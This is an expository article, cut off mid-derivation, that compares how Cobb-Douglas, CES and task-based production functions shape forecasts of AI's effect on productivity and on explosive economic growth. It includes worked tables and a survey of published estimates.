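# How AI growth results change across Cobb-Douglas, CES and task-based production functions

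## Production functions, elasticity of substitution and kinds of growth

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs, usually capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. Economists who study what artificial intelligence might do to growth and wages rely heavily on these formulas because nobody has data from an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. Three forms dominate the literature. The Cobb-Douglas form, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas introduced in 1928, gives each input a fixed share of income. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form lets those shares change as one input becomes plentiful. Task-based models break production into separate tasks and include a rule for which of them machines do.

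Two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can still reach opposite forecasts because they use different production functions. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and he said that crucial assumptions should at least be reasonably realistic. The form of the production function is often crucial in this sense.

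### Output, inputs and shares

Output is Y = F(K, L), where K is capital and L is labour. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, because a second identical factory with identical staff should produce the same amount as the first. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other input held fixed. It is written as a partial derivative, F_K for capital and F_L for labour. An input's marginal product normally falls as the input becomes more plentiful, so a tenth tractor adds little on a farm with one driver.

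In competitive markets marginal products also determine incomes. A firm that pays workers less than their marginal product will lose them to a rival, and a firm that pays more loses money on the last people it hired. The wage therefore settles at F_L, and the rental price of capital at F_K. Under constant returns these payments use up output exactly:

$$K F_K + L F_L = Y$$

The labour share is the fraction of income that workers receive, L·F_L/Y. The capital share is K·F_K/Y, and the two sum to one. In industrial countries, the labour share and the growth rate of output per person have both been roughly constant over long periods (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). Nicholas Kaldor pointed out both regularities in 1957, and growth theorists have built their models to fit them ever since.

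### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose ovens become one per cent cheaper to rent, relative to the wages of bakers. A bakery that wants to make the same number of loaves will use somewhat more oven and somewhat less baker. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the mix moves:

$$\sigma = \frac{d\ln(K/L)}{d\ln(F_L/F_K)}$$

with output held constant. If the ratio of ovens to bakers rises by half a per cent, σ is 0.5. If it rises by two per cent, σ is 2.

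John Hicks and Joan Robinson independently devised the elasticity of substitution, in 1932 and 1933. According to Knoblach and Stöckl's survey (2019), *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, Hicks was interested in how the supply of an input affects the distribution of income. When ovens became one per cent cheaper, the bakery used σ per cent more of them per baker, so its spending on ovens relative to bakers changed by about σ − 1 per cent. If σ is 0.5, that is a fall of half a per cent, so ovens take a smaller share of spending even though the bakery uses more of them per baker. If σ is 2, their share grows. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

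The same arithmetic applies to consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of a gross complement to other goods, since households spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are gross substitutes, and spending moved towards factory goods as they became abundant.

When σ is zero, known as the Leontief case, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes. Output is then a weighted sum of the two, and a firm buys only the input that is cheaper per unit of output, unless they cost the same. Most of the argument about AI concerns values between these extremes, particularly whether σ is above or below one.

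The definition concerns small changes from a given starting point, so σ may have a different value when an economy has a hundred times as much capital per worker.

### Cobb-Douglas and CES

The Cobb-Douglas function is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where A is the overall level of productivity and α is a number between zero and one. Growth in A corresponds to what statisticians measure as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. Capital's marginal product is αY/K, so the capital share is α whatever the quantities of capital and labour. The elasticity σ equals one everywhere on the function.

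Conversely, if a production function has constant returns and σ is always one, it must be Cobb-Douglas. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* gives a short proof. Under constant returns, σ equals the percentage change in output per worker that goes with a one per cent change in the wage. If σ is always one, the wage and output per worker move in proportion, so labour's share never changes. Capital's share is then constant too, so one per cent more capital per worker always raises output per worker by the same α per cent. Only the Cobb-Douglas function has that property.

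Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES function in a 1961 paper whose making Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. They wanted something more flexible because income shares were visibly not constant within individual industries. Their function, with the same letters as before, is

$$Y = A\left[\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

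As σ approaches 1, this formula converges to the Cobb-Douglas function with exponent α, so Cobb-Douglas belongs to the CES family. The limit is necessary because setting σ = 1 directly would mean dividing by zero.

CES functions with different values of σ behave alike when capital and labour are in balance, but very differently when capital grows while labour stays fixed. With A = 1, α = ½ and one unit of labour, output is 2K/(K + 1) when σ = ½, √K when σ = 1, and ((√K + 1)/2)² when σ = 2.

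| Capital | Output, σ = ½ | Labour share | Output, σ = 1 | Labour share | Output, σ = 2 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.16 | 50% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 10.0 | 50% | 30.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 99.9% | 31.6 | 50% | 266 | 3% |

With σ = ½, output never exceeds 2, however much capital is added. For any σ below one, the ceiling is A(1−α)^(σ/(σ−1)) times L. Extra capital eventually adds almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to workers, who supply the scarce input.

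Knoblach and Stöckl explain that capital's marginal product tends to zero both when σ is below one and when it equals one. Output has a limit only when σ is below one. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the marginal product falls slowly enough that output grows without limit as capital is added.

With σ = 2, the marginal product levels off at ¼, and output becomes very nearly proportional to capital. Labour is no longer essential. With no workers, this economy would still produce K/4, whereas at σ = 1 or below it would produce nothing.

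That floor under capital's marginal product matters for growth because new capital comes from saved output. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows by sY − dK. When σ is one or less, output per unit of capital falls towards zero as capital accumulates, until new investment only replaces what wears out. Growth from accumulation alone then stops. When σ is above one, output per unit of capital cannot drop below its floor. In the example, a saving rate of 30 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent would give 0.3 × ¼ − 0.05, or 2.5 per cent growth a year forever, without any new inventions. Solow in 1956 and John Pitchford in 1960 found that a high enough σ permits perpetual growth of this kind. *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* builds a growth theory on the same property, a marginal product of capital that stays above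 zero even though some inputs are fixed.

### Building output from tasks

The Cobb-Douglas and CES functions written so far treat capital and labour as two aggregate inputs. Task models instead break production into tasks. Joseph Zeira proposed an early version in 1998, treating the tasks as intermediate goods, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gave the formulation that many later AI papers use.

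Imagine that output requires a huge number of tasks, so many that every number i between 0 and 1 can label one. Let X_i be the amount of task i that gets done. Output combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The integral adds up over tasks. This is the CES formula with a continuum of tasks instead of two inputs. Aghion and colleagues assume σ < 1, which makes each task a weak link, or bottleneck. Without any one task, there is no output, however much of the others is done. The algebra below also holds for other values of σ.

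Machines can do a fraction β of the tasks, called the automated share, and one unit of capital does one unit of such a task. Only people can do the remaining 1 − β, and one unit of labor does one unit of such a task. We assume for now that machines do every task they can.

How should firms spread K units of capital over the automated tasks? Evenly. All tasks enter the formula in the same way and each has diminishing returns, so moving a machine from a well-supplied task to a thinly supplied one always raises output. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and by the same reasoning each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. The integral now contains only two different values of X_i, one for a fraction β of the tasks and the other for the rest:

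$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Collecting the powers of β gives

$$Y = A\left[\beta^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

As long as β does not move, this is an ordinary CES function of capital and labour, with weights that depend on β.

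For σ = 1 the calculation goes through logarithms. The log of output is the log of A plus the average log of the X_i, which is β ln(K/β) + (1 − β) ln(L/(1 − β)). Undoing the logs,

$$Y = A\,c\,K^{\beta} L^{1-\beta}, \qquad c = \beta^{-\beta}(1-\beta)^{-(1-\beta)}$$

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, and the exponent on capital is now the share of tasks that are automated. The factor c hardly matters, since it lies between 1 and 2. In this case automating more tasks raises capital's exponent, and in Zeira's model long-run growth rises with that exponent.

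The derivation requires what Trammell and Korinek call the automation condition, K/β > L/(1 − β). This means there is more capital on each automated task than labour on each remaining one. If there is less, an extra machine is worth more than an extra worker, and firms will keep people on some tasks that machines could do. An economy with little capital can thus leave many automatable tasks to workers.

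The three forms are therefore nested. Cobb-Douglas is CES with σ equal to one, and a task model with constant β is a Cobb-Douglas or CES function in different notation. Choosing a CES function over a task model with constant β is not a substantive disagreement, but economists can disagree about the value of σ and whether β can rise.

An increase in β can raise output a great deal. With σ = ½ again, A = 1, one unit of labour and 100 units of capital, output is 3.96 if machines do half the tasks, and multiplying the capital stock by ten raises it by less than one per cent. If machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the same labour and 100 units of capital produce 55. A plain CES function could represent this jump only as an unexplained change in the weights.

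Aghion and colleagues point out that when σ is below one, a rise in β works like an improvement in labour and a deterioration in capital, because machines are spread over more tasks while people concentrate on fewer. When σ is above one, the effects reverse.

### Substitution within a task and between tasks

Whether machines substitute for workers has no single answer in a task model, because substitution happens both within tasks and between them. Within a task, a machine can replace a person, as when a combine harvester threshes grain that farmhands used to thresh. Substitution between tasks means making up for less of one task with more of another, which doesn't work for sowing and threshing because an unsown field produces no grain to thresh.

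*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models capital and labour as perfect substitutes within each task, though their productivity differs from task to task, and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. A firm uses machines for a task when doing so costs no more than using labour, that is, when capital's productivity at the task divided by its rental price is at least as high as labour's productivity divided by the wage.

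When firms can change which tasks they automate, the elasticity between capital and labour is larger than the elasticity between tasks, which makes measurement awkward. Suppose wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of machines. Firms shift a little towards output from the tasks that machines already do, by an amount that depends on the elasticity between tasks. They also move some borderline tasks from people to machines, which adds to the total shift towards capital. Jones and Tonetti therefore warn that σ in their model stops being the elasticity between capital and labour once automation can adjust.

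If machines and people can both do every task and are equally good at all of them, output is A(K + L). Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes, even if the tasks themselves combine in fixed proportions.

Economy-wide data combine even more effects. Knoblach and Stöckl distinguish the technical elasticity within a firm or sector from an aggregate elasticity, which also includes consumers switching between capital-intensive and labour-intensive goods. Statisticians usually estimate a third elasticity, which Knoblach and Stöckl call the effective elasticity and which also reflects the influence of institutions. An estimate of σ is of little use in an argument about AI unless we know what kind of substitution it measures.

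### Steady growth, the AK model and explosions

Growth is steady when output rises by the same percentage each year. A single invention that makes an economy ten per cent richer but leaves its later growth rate unchanged has only a level effect. In the standard theory, steady growth in output per person comes from technology that makes each worker more effective. If each worker becomes two per cent more effective every year, the workforce is constant and saving is high enough, then capital and output eventually grow at two per cent a year too. Income shares stay constant during this steady growth, which fits Kaldor's regularities.

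The AK model needs no such progress. Output is proportional to capital alone, Y = AK, where A is now the output from one unit of capital. The textbook chapter *Endogenous Growth Models* credits the model to Sergio Rebelo. Capital and output grow indefinitely at the rate sA − d because capital has no diminishing returns. A CES economy with σ above one approaches this model as its capital accumulates, and a task economy in which machines do everything is an AK economy. Whether growth in an AK economy is fast or slow, it is steady as long as A is constant.

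Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways for growth to depart from a steady rate. In a Type I explosion, or accelerating growth, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. The simplest example is an AK economy in which A improves at a rate g. Output then grows at g + sA − d, which rises with A. Suppose people save 20 per cent of output (s), 5 per cent of capital wears out each year (d), and A starts at 0.4 and improves by 2 per cent a year. Growth begins at 5 per cent. After about 35 years A has doubled and growth is 13 per cent, and after 70 years growth is 29 per cent.

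In a Type II explosion, a finite-time singularity, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Consider a quantity X that feeds its own growth according to

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = X^{1+\varphi}$$

If φ is zero this is ordinary exponential growth. If φ is negative the growth rate falls as X gets larger. If φ is positive, however slightly, the solution is

$$X(t) = \left(X_0^{-\varphi} - \varphi t\right)^{-1/\varphi}$$

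and it goes to infinity at the date 1/(φX₀^φ), where X₀ is the starting value. With φ = 1 and X₀ = 1 this is just 1/(1 − t). X doubles by t = ½, again by ¾ and again by ⅞, each doubling taking half as long as the last, so that infinitely many of them fit in before t = 1. Equations like this appear when discoveries help to produce further discoveries, which economists describe with an idea production function, a formula for the rate of new discoveries from research inputs and existing knowledge.

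No actual economy can produce infinite output, so the equations behind a Type II result must stop describing the economy well at some point before the singular date. How long before cannot be worked out from the mathematics alone. Popular writing about "the singularity" confuses the two types. Aghion and colleagues read Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, and Ray Kurzweil, who gives a date around 2045, as expecting Type I.

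### Symbols that change meaning

These papers use some of the same letters to mean different things, so it helps to check each paper's notation first.

| Quantity | Aghion and colleagues | Trammell and Korinek | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies capital only | B | A | B |
| Multiplies labour only | C | B | A |
| Multiplies all output | A | – | Z |
| Elasticity of substitution | 1/(1 − ρ) | σ or ε | σ |

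A rise in A therefore means better machines in one paper and better workers in another. In the table, ρ stands for (σ − 1)/σ, so it is negative exactly when σ is below one. The HET Website uses the older convention, which reverses the sign of ρ. Aghion and colleagues switch notation within a single paper. In their example of a singularity without complete automation, σ is the exponent on ideas in the production of goods, and β is the exponent on capital in the production of ideas.

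The published chapter by Aghion and colleagues has a misprint in its basic task model, giving ρ > 0, which would make the tasks gross substitutes and reverse the argument. Charles Jones has marked the correction, ρ < 0, on a copy on Stanford's website.

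## The view that near-term gains barely depend on the form

Most forecasts of what AI will add to productivity over the next ten years don't use a value for σ. The forecasters estimate how many tasks AI can improve and by how much, then multiply the two. Their answers differ more than tenfold, but the choice of production function explains little of the difference. As long as AI improves tasks by modest amounts, Cobb-Douglas, CES and task-based models all give nearly the same gain, for a reason Charles Hulten worked out in 1978.

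### Hulten's theorem

Suppose that insurance paperwork accounts for 5 per cent of an economy's costs, and that everyone who does it becomes 1 per cent more productive. By Hulten's theorem, total output rises by 5 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent. In general, if a group of tasks has cost share s, and m is its productivity relative to the starting level, then for a small change

$$d\ln Y = s\, d\ln m$$

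If the same clerks can finish 1 per cent more paperwork, the extra paperwork is worth 1 per cent of what the economy spends on paperwork, because in a competitive market its price equals what one more unit adds to output. Firms may also move a few clerks to other work, but this adds almost nothing because the last clerk in paperwork was already worth as much there as anywhere else.

The elasticity σ determines how far the price of paperwork falls as paperwork becomes plentiful, and therefore how much later improvements are worth. It is missing from the formula because the price hardly moves after a 1 per cent improvement.

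The theorem requires an efficient economy. If a monopoly or a tax keeps workers out of an industry where they would be worth more, moving them there brings a gain that the formula does not count. The theorem also holds total capital and labour fixed, so it gives the change in TFP and leaves out any investment that follows.

### Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's reply

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in April 2024, Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to AI. He multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the fraction of those tasks where using AI would be profitable, the saving in labour costs on each, and labour's share of the tasks' cost. In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth*.

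| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| Fraction where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Labour saving per task | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labour share in those tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.8% |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The exposure figures come from different ways of rating jobs. Acemoglu took 19.9 per cent from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could save a worker significant time. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs call for and found about 60 per cent exposed in the United States. That figure is a share of tasks, but the formula uses a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two are close, which would be wrong if the exposed tasks were concentrated in a few sectors.

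Both papers base their estimates of profitability on a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that at current costs AI would be profitable in only 23 per cent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu used that number for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel objected that computing gets cheaper. If its cost falls by 22 per cent a year, as one estimate had it, the fraction rises to about half within ten years, and if it falls by 50 per cent a year, the fraction reaches 80 per cent. Neither paper had an equivalent study of language models.

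The labour savings come from experiments published in 2023. Analysts on writing tasks gained 40 per cent and customer service staff 14 per cent, which gives Acemoglu's average of 27 per cent. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrowly defined. They also pointed out that the customer service gain rose to about 25 per cent after a few months. With that higher figure, the average across the three experiments is 40 per cent.

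The exposure figure accounts for a factor of 3.0 between the two results, profitability for 2.2 and the labour saving for 1.5, which multiply to give the whole gap of nearly ten. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* also traces the disagreement to the inputs. Aghion and Bunel's own results range from 0.07 points a year with the lowest plausible inputs to 1.24 with the highest. They also used a method with no task formula, comparing AI with electricity and the computer boom of the 1990s, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

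US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026). Acemoglu's estimate would be hard to notice next to that rate, while Aghion and Bunel's would raise it by nearly half.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later estimates mostly fall between those two or somewhat above them. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviews work at the OECD and elsewhere and puts the gain at 0.3 to 0.7 points of TFP growth a year in the United States, and up to 50 per cent lower in the other G7 economies. The Penn Wharton forecast of September 2025 is much lower, at 0.15 per cent a year in Cunningham's (2025) table of such forecasts, even though it counts 40 per cent of labour income as exposed, twice Acemoglu's share.

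*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that the AI company Anthropic made from records of how people use its models. Both use Hulten's theorem, and in both, the tasks AI can do account for 18 to 20 per cent of wages. Anthropic's estimate is 0.7 to 1.2 points a year, against Acemoglu's 0.06, because Anthropic assumes a far larger speedup on each task.

Jonathan Haskel bases his central estimate on trends in investment in software, research and other intangible assets. The estimate is as much as one percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a Canadian research institute, MS2Discovery, in its notice for a 2026 talk. Most of the other forecasts use the method of Acemoglu's paper, which Haskel and Corrado call task accounting.

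Acemoglu's estimate has changed little. The 2024 draft gave 0.71 per cent over ten years, reduced to 0.55 per cent to allow for tasks that AI would find harder to learn. Lichtenberg (2026) still quoted roughly 0.55 per cent in June 2026, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. In an October 2026 interview, reported in an updated text of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu conceded that AI agents had arrived faster than expected but said that firms were slow to use them in production. A survey of 6,000 executives by Nick Bloom and coauthors gives some support to his point about firms. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), it found that about 70 per cent of firms use AI, but that AI has had little impact on productivity in the past three years. The same executives expect it to double productivity growth over the next three.

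Some of these forecasts are for TFP and others for labour productivity, which normally rises by more. Higher TFP raises the return on investment, so firms add capital, which further increases output per worker. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity.

This second step does depend on the production function, even when the improvement is small. Suppose AI makes all inputs 1 per cent more productive, the capital share is one third, and firms invest until the return on capital is back where it started. Output per worker then rises by 1.5 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, but by only 1.15 per cent if it is 0.3, because the return on extra capital falls faster when capital is harder to substitute for labour. This difference is modest compared with the tenfold gap between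 the forecasts.

### Large improvements

The argument from Hulten's theorem weakens once AI makes tasks several times more productive. To see how quickly, take the CES function over tasks and let a group with cost share s become m times as productive, while all workers and machines stay where they are. Output is multiplied by

$$\left[(1-s) + s\, m^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

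or by m^s when σ is one. Here σ is the elasticity between tasks. The next table takes s to be one third. Its entries are plain arithmetic from the formula and not forecasts.

| Improved tasks become | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as productive | 1.030 | 1.031 | 1.032 | 1.033 |
| 2 times | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 1.19 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
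| 100 times | 1.19 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16.0 |
| Infinitely productive | 1.19 | 1.50 | no limit | no limit |

In the first row, all four economies gain about 3 per cent, as Hulten's theorem predicts. In the fourth row, one economy is 19 per cent richer and another is sixteen times as rich, even though both had the same improvement in the same tasks.

The gains diverge because the tasks' cost share changes differently depending on σ. Each further 1 per cent improvement raises output by 1 per cent times the tasks' current cost share. After a tenfold improvement, that share falls from 33 per cent to 0.2 per cent when σ is 0.3, so further improvements add almost nothing. It stays at 33 per cent when σ is one. When σ is 2, it rises to 61 per cent, and each further 1 per cent improvement adds more than the last.

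Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to take account of such changes. They showed that the first-order formula leaves out elasticities of substitution, links between industries and returns to scale, all of which can matter a great deal. In the present example the first two terms are

$$\ln\frac{Y'}{Y} \approx s\ln m + \frac{1}{2}\,s(1-s)\,\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,(\ln m)^2$$

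where Y′ is output after the improvement. Hulten's theorem is the first term. The second depends on σ and grows with the square of ln m. With σ at 0.3, it takes 0.2 percentage points off a first term of 3.2 per cent when m is 1.1. When m is 2 it already takes away more than half.

The same formula applies to the published forecasts. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) provides a third case. It applies Hulten's theorem to a task-level gain of 175 per cent, extrapolated from experiments with successively larger models, and estimates a total gain of about 20 per cent over the decade. Multiplying the task-level gain by Acemoglu's exposure figure and labour share gives the same result (0.199 × 0.57 × 1.75), with no deduction for tasks where AI would not be profitable. The table gives the ten-year gain in TFP, again with all inputs left in place.

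| Inputs from | Cost share | Task-level gain | Published formula | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.6% | 27% | 0.70% | 0.48% | 0.56% | 0.63% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 17.1% | 40% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 11.3% | 175% | 19.9% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 12.2% | 15.5% |

The view holds up well for the two 2024 papers. Whatever σ is, Aghion and Bunel's inputs give roughly nine or ten times the gain that Acemoglu's do, and raising σ from 0.3 to 2 increases either result by less than half. But the same change triples the result in the third row. Multiplying a cost share by a 175 per cent gain is exact only if tasks are perfect substitutes, which I doubt anyone who used the formula this way meant to assume.

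### Infinite productivity

Jones and Tonetti, whose broader case for slow growth comes later, take the last row of the worked table as their starting point. They ask what would happen if machines did some group of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. With σ below one, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \approx 1 + \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,s$$

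where the approximation is good when s is small. At σ = ½ the percentage gain is simply the cost share.

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which they put at 2 per cent of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3, about 2 per cent if it is 0.5 and about 6 per cent if it is 0.75. They then suppose that AI does the cognitive half of all paid work, which makes s one third. At σ = 0.3 they report a gain of 18 per cent, though their formula gives 19. At σ = 0.75 output more than triples. A reader who finds the 18 per cent gain absurdly small but the tripling reasonable is in effect assuming a higher σ.

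Computers are the closest historical test. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop machine gives us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This is strong evidence against treating computing as a perfect substitute for everything else, but weaker evidence against Cobb-Douglas. If computers have a cost share of 3 per cent, roughly what Jones and Tonetti report for recent years, then at σ = 1 a 100-million-fold improvement would multiply output by only 1.7.

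### Where the freed workers go

The equation and the table both assume that every worker stays in the same job. That seems reasonable for software, since a server can't rewire a house, but it is a strange assumption for cognitive labour. If AI did all cognitive work for free, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs.

Consider an economy that uses only labour, in which anyone can do any task equally well. Tasks worth a third of costs then employ a third of the workforce. When those tasks become infinitely productive, their workers spread out over the remaining two thirds, so that every remaining task has one and a half times as many people as before. This multiplies output by 1.5, on top of the 1.19 from the original calculation, for a total of 1.78. The general limit, for σ below one, is

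$$(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

For a finite improvement the factor is [(1−s) + s·m^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)), or m^s again when σ is one. With s at one third:

| Improved tasks become | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as productive | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.033 |
| 100 times | 1.74 | 2.04 | 4.64 | 34.0 |
| Infinitely productive | 1.78 | 2.25 | no limit | no limit |

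Reallocating workers makes almost no difference in the first row, as Hulten's theorem implies for the clerks. With σ at 0.3 and an infinite improvement, reallocation raises the gain from 19 per cent to 78 per cent. Raising σ to 0.5 and leaving everyone in place would give a gain of only 50 per cent. At σ = 1 nobody has a reason to move. At σ = 2 people move into the improved tasks, and a hundredfold improvement makes the economy 34 times as rich, compared with 16 times if everyone stayed in place.

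Real economies also use capital, which limits what the extra workers can do. Jones and Tonetti's example splits costs equally between cognitive labour, other labour and capital. With that split, if displaced cognitive workers double the number of people in the other labour tasks and capital stays fixed, output rises by 48 per cent at σ = 0.3. That assumes a former accountant is as good an electrician as the people already in the trade. If retraining takes years, the gain would start near 19 per cent and approach 48 only as people learned their new jobs.

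## The view that growth can explode before every task is automated

Forecasts built on Hulten's theorem treat AI as a set of improvements that makes an economy richer once. Automation might also raise the growth rate, perhaps without limit, while people still do much of the work. This matters because complete automation may never arrive. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post, points out that fancy buildings still hire doormen even though automatic doors are common. It also argues that growth depends on the tasks firms automate rather than the tasks machines could do.

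In the models below, growth can explode while people still do many tasks if σ is one or more. When σ is below one, growth can't explode if people permanently keep some tasks.

### Zeira's model

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model is the Cobb-Douglas version of the task model, Y = AK^α L^(1−α). The exponent α is the automated share in the production of goods. (The letter β stood for it earlier, but research will soon need an automated share of its own.) Suppose that TFP grows at a rate g, the workforce is constant and people save a constant fraction of their income. A 1 per cent rise in A makes output 1 per cent higher. The extra output pays for 1 per cent more capital, which raises output by another α per cent, which pays for still more capital, and so on. The rounds add up to 1 + α + α² + …, or 1/(1−α), so long-run growth is

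$$g_Y = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

With g at 1 per cent a year, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2 per cent when they do half and 4 per cent when they do three quarters. These increases in the growth rate are permanent. If g were zero, automating more tasks would make the economy richer but leave its long-run growth at zero, because the rounds of investment only multiply g.

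Automation's long history is a problem for this model. Aghion and colleagues trace automation from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. By Zeira's formula, two centuries of it should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, and Martinez also notes that the model necessarily implies this. But Kaldor found that both are roughly constant. If α had risen from a third to a half over the twentieth century, growth would have risen by a third and capital would have ended up with half of all income.

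Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people invent new tasks as machines take over old ones. If both happen at the same rate, α stays constant, and so do growth and the capital share. This helps the model fit the past but makes it less useful as a forecast, because AI then raises long-run growth only if it automates tasks faster than people invent new ones.

### A singularity with half of the tasks automated

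Zeira took g as given. Aghion and colleagues went further and let machines help to produce the ideas that make g positive:

$$Y = A^{\eta}K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY - dK, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = K^{b}S^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

Here A is the stock of ideas, and η is the percentage by which output rises when A rises by 1 per cent. S is the number of researchers, which is constant, as is the workforce L, and λ is the exponent on S. The automated share in research is b. The exponent φ, which is below one, measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. It is the whole exponent on A, whereas in the earlier equation dX/dt = X^(1+φ) it was only the part of the exponent above one. The whole capital stock appears in both production and research, but a fixed split between them would change only the constants.

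Ideas and capital feed each other. If there are 1 per cent more ideas, output rises and the economy eventually accumulates η/(1−α) per cent more capital. If there is 1 per cent more capital, research speeds up and can support b/(1−φ) per cent more ideas at the same growth rate. Multiplying the two gives the gain of the whole loop, and growth explodes when

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{b}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

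If the loop's strength is below one, each trip around it adds less than the one before. At exactly one, the economy can keep growing at a steady rate. Above one, each trip adds more than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

If α, b and φ are all ½, the first factor is 2η and the second is 1, so growth explodes once η exceeds ½. When A is ordinary TFP, η is 1 and the gain is 2. The economy then reaches a singularity even though people still do half of the tasks in factories and offices and half of the tasks in laboratories.

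The condition is correct, but the proof Aghion and colleagues published is wrong. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and ideas together and tried to show that ideas must grow at least as fast as some positive power of A, but the last step doesn't follow. Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a neater one, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote in December 2025 when Jones gave it the problem as a test.

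That proof begins by measuring capital and ideas in units that remove their diminishing returns, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Leaving depreciation aside, the equations become

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = c_1 a^{n}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = c_2 k^{m}, \qquad n = \frac{\eta}{1-\varphi}, \quad m = \frac{b}{1-\alpha}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The product mn is the gain. A quick way to finish is to divide the first equation by the second and integrate, which shows that k^(m+1) becomes proportional to a^(n+1) as both grow. Substituting for k,

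$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^{\frac{m(n+1)}{m+1}}$$

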